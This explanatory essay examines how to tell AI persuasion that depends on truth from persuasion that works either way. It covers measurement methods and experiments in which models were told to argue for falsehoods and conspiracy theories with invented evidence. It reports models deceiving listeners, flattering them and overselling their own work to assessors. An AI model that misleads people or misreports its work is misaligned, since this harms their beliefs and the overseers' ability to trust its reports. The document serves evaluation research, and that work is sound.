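# Telling truth-tracking persuasion from truth-neutral persuasion in AI outputs

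## What separates persuasion that depends on truth from persuasion that would work either way?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are good at it, and they persuade in two ways. *Truth-tracking persuasion* relies on sound arguments, so it succeeds when the claim is true and would tend to fail if the claim were false. *Truth-neutral persuasion* succeeds about equally often whether the claim is true or false. People who evaluate AI systems need to tell these apart because they often have little besides a system's own arguments to go on. The problem is older than AI. Philosophers have long asked what connects a belief to the fact it is about, and courts keep some evidence from juries because it would influence them more than its value as proof justifies.

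In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants thirty questions. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. Participants then discussed some of their answers with an advisor. In most cases the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for one answer, whether it was right or wrong.

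Suppose a bread starter doubles in size each day and fills its jar on day 10, and a persuader (the model or person arguing for a claim) wants to convince someone that the jar was half full on day 9, which is correct. The persuader can point out that because the starter doubles each day, the jar must have been half full one day before it was full. The listener can check that step and can also test the rival answer, day 5. If the jar were half full on day 5, it would be full on day 6, and by day 10 there would be sixteen jars' worth of dough. Or the persuader can say that this question catches most people but not someone who thinks as carefully as the listener does, state day 9 with complete assurance, and add observations about yeast, hydration and what experienced bakers know. Either way, the listener may end up with the same correct belief.

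If the jar instead started empty and the starter grew by the same amount each day, the jar really would be half full on day 5. The derivation of day 9 would fail because it depends on doubling, but the compliment, the assurance and the point about yeast could all be used unchanged.

The models in the experiment did find day 5 hard to defend. When told to argue for it, they conceded in 54% of conversations, and this one puzzle produced nearly half of all the models' concessions. Eleven of the thirty questions produced none, so falsehoods evidently differ a good deal in how hard they are to argue for. Flattery, by contrast, is not among the moves that Jones and colleagues report as varying with the truth of the assigned answer, and it was the only move in a model's opening message that predicted success. They did not assign flattery at random, though, so its link with success may partly reflect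 listeners who were already receptive.

### Where the test comes from

The question "would it have worked anyway?" comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick (1981) proposed that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. On the usual reading, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, it means that the person does not believe the claim in the possible situations most like the actual one where the claim is false. Nozick added a second condition, that the person still believes the claim in similar situations where it remains true. Belief that meets both conditions is called "truth-tracking", which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as following the truth across close possible situations. Persuasion that depends on truth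 needs both conditions too, because a persuader who never convinces anyone would still satisfy the first.

Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, mainly because it leads to very odd pairs of verdicts. It allows George to know that he has hands, because he would notice if they were gone. Yet it implies that he cannot know that he is not the handless victim of a demon who feeds him illusions of hands, because such a victim would believe exactly what George believes. This is a serious objection to a theory of knowledge, since knowledge ought to carry over from a claim to its obvious consequences. The objection is much weaker when sensitivity is applied to persuasion, because no one has reason to expect persuasive force to carry over in that way. Any argument against the demon's existence would keep its appeal even if the demon existed.

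Nozick himself noticed another problem with his simple condition, and it is useful here. A grandmother sees her grandson on a visit and can tell that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have told her he was fine, to spare her, and she would have believed them. The simple condition therefore implies that she doesn't know he is well, although she plainly does. Nozick responded by tying the condition to the method by which she formed the belief. If the boy had been ill and she had still used the method of looking at him, she would not have concluded that he was well. This repair has not settled what knowledge is, since Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* presents thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's theory. But an evaluator can use the example to distinguish a source that tracks the truth, such as looking at the boy, from one that would produce the same belief either way,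 such as the family's reassurance.

Others have drawn the line by genre or style. Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 blog essay about political argument, calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for whoever is right, at least under good conditions. Rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric, since a tobacco company can hire film-makers as good as a health agency's, and a side that relies on them can only "win by coincidence". This idea is very close to the counterfactual test, but genre is too coarse for sorting actual arguments, because a moving film may contain the decisive fact and a persuader can fake a derivation. Style has the same drawback. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) treats persuasive language as a style of writing that uses rhetorical devices to influence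 the reader, and contrasts persuading with convincing, which works through evidence and logical demonstration. This definition suits the paper's aim of measuring how persuasive a text sounds, and the paper grants that persuasion can be sound or unsound. But the definition doesn't settle whether a given text would have worked for the opposite claim.

### Truth of the conclusion, truth of the statements, and the source of the force

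Three questions about an argument are easily confused: whether its conclusion is true, whether its individual statements are true, and whether its power to convince depends on the conclusion being true. Answering one does not answer the others.

When a car accelerates forward, a helium balloon inside it drifts forward too, because the heavier air presses towards the back. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used both people and models as advisors, a human advisor supported the true answer by saying that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". This is nonsense, and nothing about it favours forwards over backwards, so an advisor assigned to defend the opposite answer could have used it unchanged. Human advisors made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer. The model in that experiment did so in about 5%, mostly by getting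 a detail wrong inside an otherwise correct argument. Such an argument may still depend on the truth for its persuasive force, even though it contains a falsehood.

Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which passively leaves out something relevant. In an interview with the magazine *Health*, which Time carried, Rogers gave an example from his own inbox. When he finds an email he should have answered weeks ago, he looks out of the window for a few seconds thinking about it, then replies, "I've been thinking about your email." The same words would have left the same impression after three weeks of real thought. On a larger scale, tobacco companies paid for accurate research into other causes of disease,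 which drew attention away from smoking.

A palterer, who misleads with true statements, is constrained because suitable true statements are not always available. Persuaders who are allowed to lie seem not to limit themselves this way. Jones and colleagues found misleading statements without any outright false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. But their advisors were explicitly allowed to deceive, and a model that has learned to avoid checkable falsehoods might behave quite differently. Misleading statements were also harder to identify than false ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, two human raters scored 0.76 on whether a conversation contained false statements and only 0.36 on whether it contained misleading ones. Checking an argument sentence by sentence is therefore least reliable for statements that are true but misleading,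 which are the kind a careful deceiver would choose.

### Why one argument rarely settles it

Suppose someone reads a message about the sourdough jar that contains both the derivation and the compliment, and comes away believing the answer is day 9. The text alone can't show which of the two persuaded them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case of a woman who sees a blue jay in her back yard, and so has excellent grounds for believing that an animal is there, but who believes it because a notorious liar told her. Similarly, a message may contain a sound derivation but persuade a reader through its tone. Another reader of the same message, who works through the steps, may be responding to the truth.

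Watching a persuader argue for a single claim also usually can't show whether success depended on the claim's truth, because the evaluator can't see what would have happened if a true claim had been false, or a false one true. The exception is a listener who checks every step of a valid proof from established premises. In other cases, the natural approach is to look at the persuader's method across many claims, some true and some false, and compare how often it succeeds with each. Evaluators can express this comparison as a number. Reliabilists in epistemology similarly proposed that a justified belief is one that comes from a process yielding mostly true beliefs. On this view, a correct guess is not a justified belief, because guessing is an unreliable process.

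Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty called the generality problem. The same process can be described broadly or narrowly, and its reliability can depend on the description. Vision, for example, is reliable in good light and unreliable in the dark. Similarly, "arguing by derivation" may track truth with listeners who check the argument but not with those who skim it. "What this model does when it must defend an assigned answer to a physics puzzle before undergraduates" is a narrower method, and a result about it may not hold for another model or audience. It is not clear that there is a correct level of description, but an evaluator can at least state which persuader, which listeners and what range of claims a result covers.

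An accidental match with the truth can be mistaken for tracking it. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a county full of fake barns in which all the fakes happen to be green and the real barns red. A visitor who believes there is a red barn ahead has a sensitive belief, meaning one she wouldn't hold if it were false, but only because of the colors of the barns. Similarly, if a model happened to flatter people only when it was right, its flattery would be a good guide to truth until the next version of the model.

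### Experts and other middle cases

Much everyday persuasion depends on truth only indirectly. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis has usually not checked the reasoning and would probably have accepted a wrong diagnosis too. For that single claim, the doctor's authority persuades regardless of truth. But the patient's trust may rest on the doctor's record, and it would be weaker if the doctor had usually been wrong. This kind of deference tracks truth as long as whatever made the doctor right before is still operating.

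Jones and colleagues found that a language model's record of being right did not protect participants when the model later argued for a wrong answer. In their first experiment, participants learned after each conversation whether the model had been right. A model that had been right four times in a row and then argued for a wrong answer persuaded the participant 96% of the time. There were only 24 such conversations, and the experimenters had deliberately chosen questions on which the participant felt unsure. Participants did pay attention to the record, since a model that had been wrong four times in a row succeeded less often in its last conversation, though still 61% of the time.

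Fluency and apparent command of detail are middle cases too. Among people they carry some information, since it is hard to speak at length and in detail about an unfamiliar subject. Language models weaken that link. The Argument's *Who is arguing for?* quotes the journalist Joe Weisenthal, who became cynical about debate altogether because a model could assemble a "cogent-sounding argument in favor of virtually any position." He is right that a cue loses its value once persuaders can easily produce it for either side, but his cynicism goes further than the evidence, since the models could not hold their position on day 5.

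More worryingly, persuaders could target the cues directly. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the prospect of "supernormal arguments", which a strong enough search would find by optimising for whatever makes people judge an argument plausible, without staying close to the truth. Better critical habits would help against ordinary bad arguments, but they might help much less against a persuader that optimises for getting past those habits.

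### Why evaluators need the distinction

People approve, correct and train AI systems partly by judging what the systems write about their own answers and work. An assessor, the person or model that decides whether to accept a claim in an AI evaluation, may read a long report claiming that a piece of software works. The assessor's acceptance is evidence that the software works if the report would persuade only when it does, but not if the report would persuade either way. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes current systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience, and it concerns the tasks whose results an assessor is least able to check independently.

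Claims about software can usually be tested, but many questions in moral philosophy have no known answers to check against, which makes them the hard case. Suppose a well-meaning AI system arrives at a mistaken theory of ethics and argues for it better than anyone has argued for a moral theory before. People could adopt the theory and act on it in ways that later generations cannot undo. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. Having professional philosophers grade an AI's arguments would reward arguments that sound right to those philosophers, whether or not they are right. Proposals to penalise a model for convincing its graders of errors only work when someone can prove the errors, which is rarely possible in moral philosophy.

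The counterfactual is hard even to state for basic moral principles. In the sourdough example, one could change how the starter grows and ask what would happen to each argument. But many philosophers think that a basic moral principle, if true, is true in every possible situation, so there is no situation in which it is false. Mathematics shares this feature, but there people can check a proof instead.

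An evaluator can still run a partial test without knowing the right answers, by having the same persuader argue for a moral claim before one group of philosophers and against it before another. At most one of two contradictory claims is true, so a persuader that wins equally often on both sides across many questions is not succeeding because of the truth. If one side wins more often, the evaluator learns less, because the philosophers may have followed the truth or may have already leaned toward that side.

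## How can an evaluator measure whether persuasion tracks truth?

Having the same persuader argue both sides of many questions works best when the evaluator already knows the answers, because the evaluator can then compare how often the persuader succeeds for true claims and for false ones. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments this way, and their design shows most of what such a measurement needs and much of what can make it unreliable.

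### The basic experiment

The questions need definite answers that assessors do not already know for sure. Jones and colleagues tested their two-option questions on 90 students, who chose correctly 47% of the time. In the experiment, each assessor first answers alone and rates their confidence from 0 to 100%. The experimenter randomly assigns the persuader a side, regardless of which answer is correct or which one the persuader believes. The persuader and assessor then talk, for up to five minutes in this study, and the assessor answers and rates their confidence again.

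A conversation counts as a success if the assessor at first disagrees with the persuader's assigned side but ends up choosing it. The count excludes assessors who agreed from the start, because they could give the same answer afterwards without having listened. Some unsure assessors will still switch without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance rate as (1 − c)/2, where c is the assessor's initial confidence as a fraction. The rate falls from 50% for an assessor with no confidence to zero for one who is certain. At 20% confidence it is 40%, so a persuader who wins over 45% of such assessors beats chance by only five percentage points.

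An evaluator can also start with people who are undecided. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and kept only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the researchers measured how far belief moved towards the model's side. An advantage of this design is that similar people hear each side. But a fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. If people respond better to a model that affirms what they half believe than to one that denies it, the design cannot separate that preference from an effect of truth. Adding true claims that sound doubtful would help to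 separate them.

### From success rates to evidence

The *truth advantage* is the persuader's success rate for true claims minus its success rate for false ones. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, ConvinceMe, that included a similar score. A model argued for true and false statements, and a jury of other models assessed each statement before and after reading the argument. The score was the difference in persuasiveness between true and false statements.

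The truth advantage tells the evaluator how much truth helps a persuader. An assessor who has just been convinced needs to know how likely the claim is to be true, and for that it is better to divide the two rates than to subtract them. The *likelihood ratio* of being persuaded is the probability of being persuaded if the claim is true, divided by the probability of being persuaded if it is false. Legal scholars use the same kind of ratio to describe how much a piece of evidence proves. By Bayes' rule, it converts the odds before the conversation into the odds after it:

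odds that the claim is true, given persuasion = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical example, persuader A convinces assessors of 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 3, while persuader B convinces them of 80% of both, a ratio of 1. If each argues for 100 true claims and 100 false ones, A succeeds 80 times, and 60 of those claims are true, so an assessor whom A has convinced is right 75% of the time. B is more persuasive, succeeding 160 times, but only half of those claims are true, so B's success gives no information about whether a claim is true.

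Only 40 of the 120 claims that A fails to establish are true, so an assessor who remains unconvinced has reason to lower their belief in the claim.

Persuaders with the same truth advantage can have different likelihood ratios. One that convinces assessors of 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones has the same 40-point advantage as one with rates of 45% and 5%. If true and false claims are equally common, however, assessors convinced by the first persuader are right 64% of the time, and those convinced by the second are right 90% of the time.

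The starting odds also matter, and they are often worse than even. If only one in ten of A's claims is true, an assessor convinced by A is right 25% of the time. If an assessor gets 70% of two-option questions right alone, a persuader with a randomly assigned side is right only 30% of the time when the two disagree. If that persuader is A and the assessor is persuaded, A's claim has a 56% chance of being true.

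Some studies measure accuracy directly. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) had persuaders push people towards correct or incorrect answers in a quiz with a reward, and measured how their accuracy changed. This is close to what an evaluator cares about, but combining the results for correct and incorrect answers can hide a lot of persuasion. If half the assessors start out right and the persuader argues against every assessor's initial answer, A raises their accuracy from 50% to 70%. B leaves it at 50%, as if it had convinced nobody, although four in five assessors have changed their answers.

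Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, helps separate a persuader's general force from its dependence on truth. Suppose that each argument gives the assessor an impression of strength, and that the assessor accepts the claim if the impression exceeds some threshold. The impressions follow one bell curve for true claims and another, equally wide, for false ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d-prime*. To calculate it, the evaluator converts each success rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it, and subtracts the z-score for false claims from the z-score for true ones. This gives 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1, for A and 0 for B.

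Flattery that makes assessors more willing to accept any claim would lower the threshold without changing d-prime. If it raised A's success with false claims from 20% to 50%, the same d-prime would imply that A's success with true claims rose to 86%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.7, so the people A convinced would have less reason to believe the claim.

| Invented persuader | Success, true claims | Success, false claims | Truth advantage | Likelihood ratio | Convinced assessor right, at even odds | d-prime |
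|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 3 | 75% | 1.1 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| A with flattery | 86% | 50% | 36 points | 1.7 | 63% | 1.1 |

Two success rates are not enough to test the assumption of equal bell curves. The assessors' confidence ratings could help, because they show how acceptance would change with a stricter or looser threshold.

### How many conversations it takes

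Real gaps may be much smaller than A's. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, language models succeeded 81% of the time for true claims and 71% for false ones. At even odds, that would leave a convinced assessor right only 53% of the time. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. A standard approximation for the number of conversations needed on each side is

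n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. With rates of 0.81 and 0.71, the formula gives about 280 conversations per side. Detecting A's much larger gap would take only about 20, while detecting a gap between 81% and 76% would take more than 1,000. These counts include only conversations in which the assessor initially disagreed with the assigned side. If assessors initially agree half the time, the experiment has to be twice as large.

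Small experiments can therefore easily miss a modest truth advantage. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues included 140 final conversations with a language model, roughly 70 per side. By the same approximation, an experiment that size would detect a ten-point gap less than a third of the time. The formula also treats every conversation as independent. The same people and questions usually appear in several conversations, in which case the evaluator needs more conversations and an analysis that accounts for the repetition.

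### What else can create or hide a gap

If an evaluator counts only disagreements, the success rates for true and false claims come from different assessors, and often from different questions. When there are two options, an assessor who disagrees with a true claim is wrong, and one who disagrees with a false claim is right. In the trial run by Jones and colleagues, students got a question about a canoe right 19% of the time and one about a lottery right 88% of the time. With randomly assigned sides, the persuader would be defending the truth in 81% of disagreements about the canoe but in only 12% of those about the lottery. If people were easier to persuade about the canoe, the persuader would appear to have a truth advantage, even if people were equally easy to persuade whichever answer it defended.

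The remedy is to have the persuader argue both sides of each question, before different assessors, and to compare success within questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had models swap sides in some debates because some positions may be easier to defend than others. Swapping sides does not remove differences between assessors, though. People who answered the canoe question correctly may know something that helps them resist a bad argument. An evaluator should not try to remove that difference entirely, because it may be one of the ways truth helps a persuader. As a result, the size of a truth advantage depends on both the persuader and the group of assessors.

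Evaluators also need to control for prior confidence. In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues tested persuasion on questions participants felt unsure about, with average confidence of 21% and 23%. In the third, they used the question each participant was most confidently right about, with average confidence of 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Comparing persuasion success across these experiments would mix the effect of truth with the effect of confidence. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring confidence beforehand, balancing it between true and false claims, and reporting the truth advantage separately for confident and unconfident assessors.

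Starting everyone from a neutral position solves part of the problem but can make persuaders look too similar. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used AI models as assessors, and when these began with no opinion, the strongest and weakest persuaders differed by only 6.3 percentage points. To address this, the paper uses topics on which the assessor has already taken a side and has the persuader argue the opposite. Using undecided participants, as Costello and colleagues did, is still a reasonable way to compare two sides fairly, but it gives less evidence of how a persuader would do against someone who already holds a view.

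An evaluator can also mistake the effect of a good track record for the effect of truth. If a persuader has been right in every conversation so far, the assessor may accept its next true claim because they have learned to trust it. To separate the two effects, Jones and colleagues looked only at first conversations, when the persuader had no record, and at final conversations in which the truth of the model's side did not depend on its record. Differences in how often claims are true can also hide the effect of a good record. In their fourth experiment, they planned to test whether a good record made persuaders more successful by comparing final conversations with first ones. The comparison showed no significant gain, but about 80% of the first conversations involved a true claim, compared with half of the final ones. When they instead used first conversations with randomly assigned sides,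 the language model's success rose from 74% to 90%. Order can matter even without feedback on who was right. In the quiz study with rewards, the models became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not. Evaluators should therefore spread true and false claims evenly over a session.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, language models openly abandoned their assigned side in 8% of conversations when that side was false, and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. An evaluator might exclude these conversations to measure the force of the arguments alone, but a model may concede because the assessor reasoned well, and excluding that conversation discards a case in which the truth won. In the pooled analysis, only 12 of 677 conversations contained a concession, yet the overall truth advantage was statistically significant with them and just short of significance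 without them, so it is safest to report both results. The evaluator also needs to look for models that quietly fail to argue their side, because a check for open concessions caught only about 30% of those cases.

Refusals raise the same issue on a larger scale. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to argue for conspiracy theories, it complied in 21% of conversations. In most of the others, it argued against the theory. Counting every conversation under its randomly assigned side, even when the model didn't comply, measures how the model behaves in use. Counting only compliant conversations comes closer to measuring how persuasive the model can be, but may make the comparison unfair. If a model refuses to defend the most absurd theories, the remaining ones will be easier to defend, while the debunking conversations will still include the absurd ones. For their studies with GPT-4o, Costello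 and colleagues therefore estimated whether the model would have complied if told to argue the other side. They could then compare the conversations in which it defended a conspiracy with debunking conversations about conspiracies it would have defended.

A model can also refuse indirectly, by correcting a false claim it was asked to support, and this is harder to spot than an outright refusal. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. One test asked for paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead. When its paragraphs did support the false claim, they succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. A model can therefore score low on promoting falsehoods because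 it usually declines, even if it is very persuasive when it complies. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from persuasive success.

Suppose the invented persuader B still convinces 80% of assessors whenever it argues, but now declines to defend three quarters of false claims. Its success rate for false claims drops to 20%, and its likelihood ratio rises to 4, which is better than A's. People do gain information when this version of B convinces them. But all of it comes from B's choice of what to argue for, and it would disappear if someone removed the safeguard that makes B decline or if B were sincerely mistaken about which claims are false.

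That last possibility points to the most difficult confound, which is that the true side is usually also the side the model believes. A model might argue better for whatever it already believes, in which case its apparent truth advantage would not protect anyone when the model is sincerely wrong. Carro and colleagues tested the effect of belief by measuring models' opinions before any debate. They asked four models 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. In the debates that followed, models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues describe their measure of belief as relatively weak, and they could not measure a truth advantage because the questions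 had no agreed answers.

To separate a claim's truth from the persuader's belief in it, an evaluator needs questions with known answers, including some that the persuader gets wrong. The evaluator can then compare claims that are true and believed, true but not believed, false but believed, and false and not believed. Jones and colleagues could do this with their human persuaders, who had answered every question themselves and argued against their own initial answer in 48% of conversations. They could not do it with the language models, whose own answers were correct. Evaluators most need to measure persuasion for false claims that a model believes, but checkable questions that models get wrong will become harder to find as models improve.

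### Following belief during and after the conversation

A score based on belief before and after a conversation leaves out what happened during it, and averaging these scores can hide differences in how many people shifted substantially. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, arguments for and against conspiracies moved belief by similar amounts on average, but arguments against them produced shifts of 40 points or more in 16% of participants, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

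*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system in which participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before a conversation, after each message from the persuader, and at the end. A language model also scores each of the persuader's messages for its use of logic, emotion and authority. The participants fell into two groups. One group of 44 people changed their ratings by about 4 points on average. The other 40 people changed theirs by about 44 points, shifting a lot early on and then moving partway back. The average over all participants would be about 23 points, which is far from either group's average.

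Collecting a rating after every message helps an evaluator see which message moved someone. In the sourdough example, ratings after the compliment and after the derivation could suggest which one persuaded the listener. But Moore and colleagues used mostly subjective claims, such as "Social media are making people stupid", so we can't tell from their data whether belief moved more readily towards the truth. Repeated ratings may also change how people respond, for instance by making them want to appear consistent. The method would be more useful for measuring truth-tracking if someone combined it with known-answer questions and randomly assigned sides.

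Moore and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about replacing human assessors with AI models, even though doing so is cheaper and spares people from deception. They tested simulated assessors against a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Ordinary language models playing the assessor moved more in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, repetition moved the simulated assessor by 89 points and GPT-5 moved it by less than one. A simulator that tracked a network of related beliefs resisted the repetition. But the simulators differed little in how closely they matched the recorded responses of real people, so it isn't clear that the more elaborate simulator is a good substitute for people either.

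Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object to measuring persuasion by short-term changes in attitude. They argue that this treats persuasion as a response to a stimulus, when it depends on what people think they are talking to and unfolds over a longer time. In transcripts of an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, they found participants dismissing the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Someone who believes that a chatbot draws on all available knowledge may defer to the same arguments. Wardle and colleagues conclude that researchers may credit the arguments with effects that come from people's prior beliefs about the chatbot.

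This objection is stronger against a simple belief-change score than against a comparison of true and false claims. If people accept a claim only because they trust the machine, they should accept false claims about as often as true ones, and the truth advantage will be close to zero. The comparison would reveal the problem but not its cause. Asking participants beforehand how they think the system works would help explain it.

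It is harder to measure whether true claims gain an advantage over time. People might check what they were told the next day and drop the false claims, or they might forget the arguments and keep the conclusions. Following participants for several weeks would show which happens, but researchers who have persuaded someone of a falsehood have a duty to correct it promptly. Costello and colleagues did so before participants left the study, and Jones and colleagues gave participants the correct answers at the end of the session. Experimenters therefore cannot ethically collect long-term data on false claims of any consequence.

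## Do AI systems persuade better when they argue for the truth?

AI systems sometimes persuade better when they argue for the truth, but usually not by much. When listeners are unsure, the models researchers have tested persuade them of falsehoods about as well as of truths. Arguing for the truth helps mainly when the listener is already confident of the right answer, and even then a model arguing against it often changes their mind. The tested models date from 2024 to early 2026, and none is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

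### Undecided people and conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults, each of whom discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI had retrained to almost never refuse requests. The researchers told the model to argue its assigned side as compellingly as it could and allowed it to invent evidence. The 1,092 participants began with an average belief of 55 out of 100. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

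The 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1-point advantage for arguing against the theory to a 4-point advantage for arguing in favour. A sizeable average advantage for the truth is therefore unlikely, unless it is masked by people's preference for being agreed with.

Study 2 repeated the experiment on 814 people using the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place. The safeguards made little difference, as the model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, the same share as the retrained version. Belief rose by 11.9 points among people who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.9 points among those who heard the case against it. The sizes of the two changes again did not differ significantly.

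One participant in this study suspected that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control behaviour, and rated the theory 49 out of 100. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and supplied fabricated evidence. By the end, the participant was urging people to stand up to those in power and rated the theory 99. In a second conversation, another copy of GPT-4o explained that the trails are mostly condensation, which lowered the rating to 10.

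A jump that large was unusual. In Study 1, shifts of 40 points or more were over twice as common among people who heard a case against their theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing big changes of mind. But the scale may explain some of the difference. Participants started slightly above the middle on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

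Participants in Study 1 also thought better of the model that was misleading them. They rated its arguments stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it told them more they hadn't heard before (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10), and found it more collaborative. They judged the two models about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among people who heard the case for the conspiracy. Study 2 showed much the same pattern. An evaluator who relied on these participants to judge which model argued better would have picked the misleading one.

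But this preference did not hold across the whole project. When the researchers pooled all the conversations in which a model had followed its instructions, participants rated the models that argued against conspiracies somewhat higher. It therefore seems that people's opinions of an argument are generally a poor guide to its truth but don't consistently favor falsehood.

Corrections did favour the truth. After the model had argued for their conspiracy theory, participants read a warning that it might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the transcript and tried to rebut each false claim. In Study 1 belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In Study 4 the researchers gave everyone a corrective conversation, and the effect of arguing against a conspiracy persisted afterwards. An evaluator could not simply copy this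 method, because the correcting model also had the first model's instructions, which specified the side to argue.

### Newer models, and what people would share

Study 4 had 1,272 participants and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, all released between mid-2025 and early 2026. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when it argued against. The figures were 20.9 and 18.5 for Grok, and 16.1 and 25.3 for Gemini. These three models show no consistent truth advantage, since Claude was better at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them.

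When the models promoted conspiracies, 41% of Claude's checkable supporting claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Yet Claude raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model can evidently mislead people even when fewer than half of its checkable supporting claims are false.

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theories it was told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points among the people it talked to under that instruction. This doesn't show that those people would have noticed if GPT-5.2 had tried to deceive them. In Study 3, simply telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments had a similar but weaker effect, reducing its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds.

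The project's clearest truth advantage was in what people said they would share. Before and after the conversation, participants in Study 4 wrote a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory and rated how likely they would be to publish it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share who would probably publish a supporting post fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish an opposing one rose by 22 points. Among those who heard the case for it, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the model followed its instructions, arguing against a conspiracy changed posting intentions about three times as much as arguing for one.

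The difference in posting was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the model's side, so it did not come from a difference in belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. If so, assessors might judge more carefully when they have to defend their judgements to others. The experiment didn't test this, since every participant imagined the same kind of public post and nobody published anything.

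### Confidence and the chance to argue back

True answers should have a better chance of persuading on reasoning questions, because a listener can check at least some of the argument. Jones and colleagues found pooled success rates of 81% for true answers and 71% for false ones. These rates cover GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and GPT-5 from August 2025.

The ten-point gap is an average over very different situations. In the first experiment, each participant's last conversation was about a question they felt unsure about. The model succeeded in 76% of those conversations when it argued for true answers and 82% when it argued for false ones, a difference that could be chance. Each participant's first conversation was about something they felt sure about. In those conversations, across the first two experiments, the model succeeded 84% of the time with true answers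 and 57% with false ones.

Across all four experiments, the truth advantage grew with the listener's confidence in their own answer. The fitted estimate rises from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Almost all of the growth came from people who started with the right answer and so had some reason to reject a bad argument. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance of talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who started with the wrong answer, the chance of talking them into the right one fell only from 83% to 77%.

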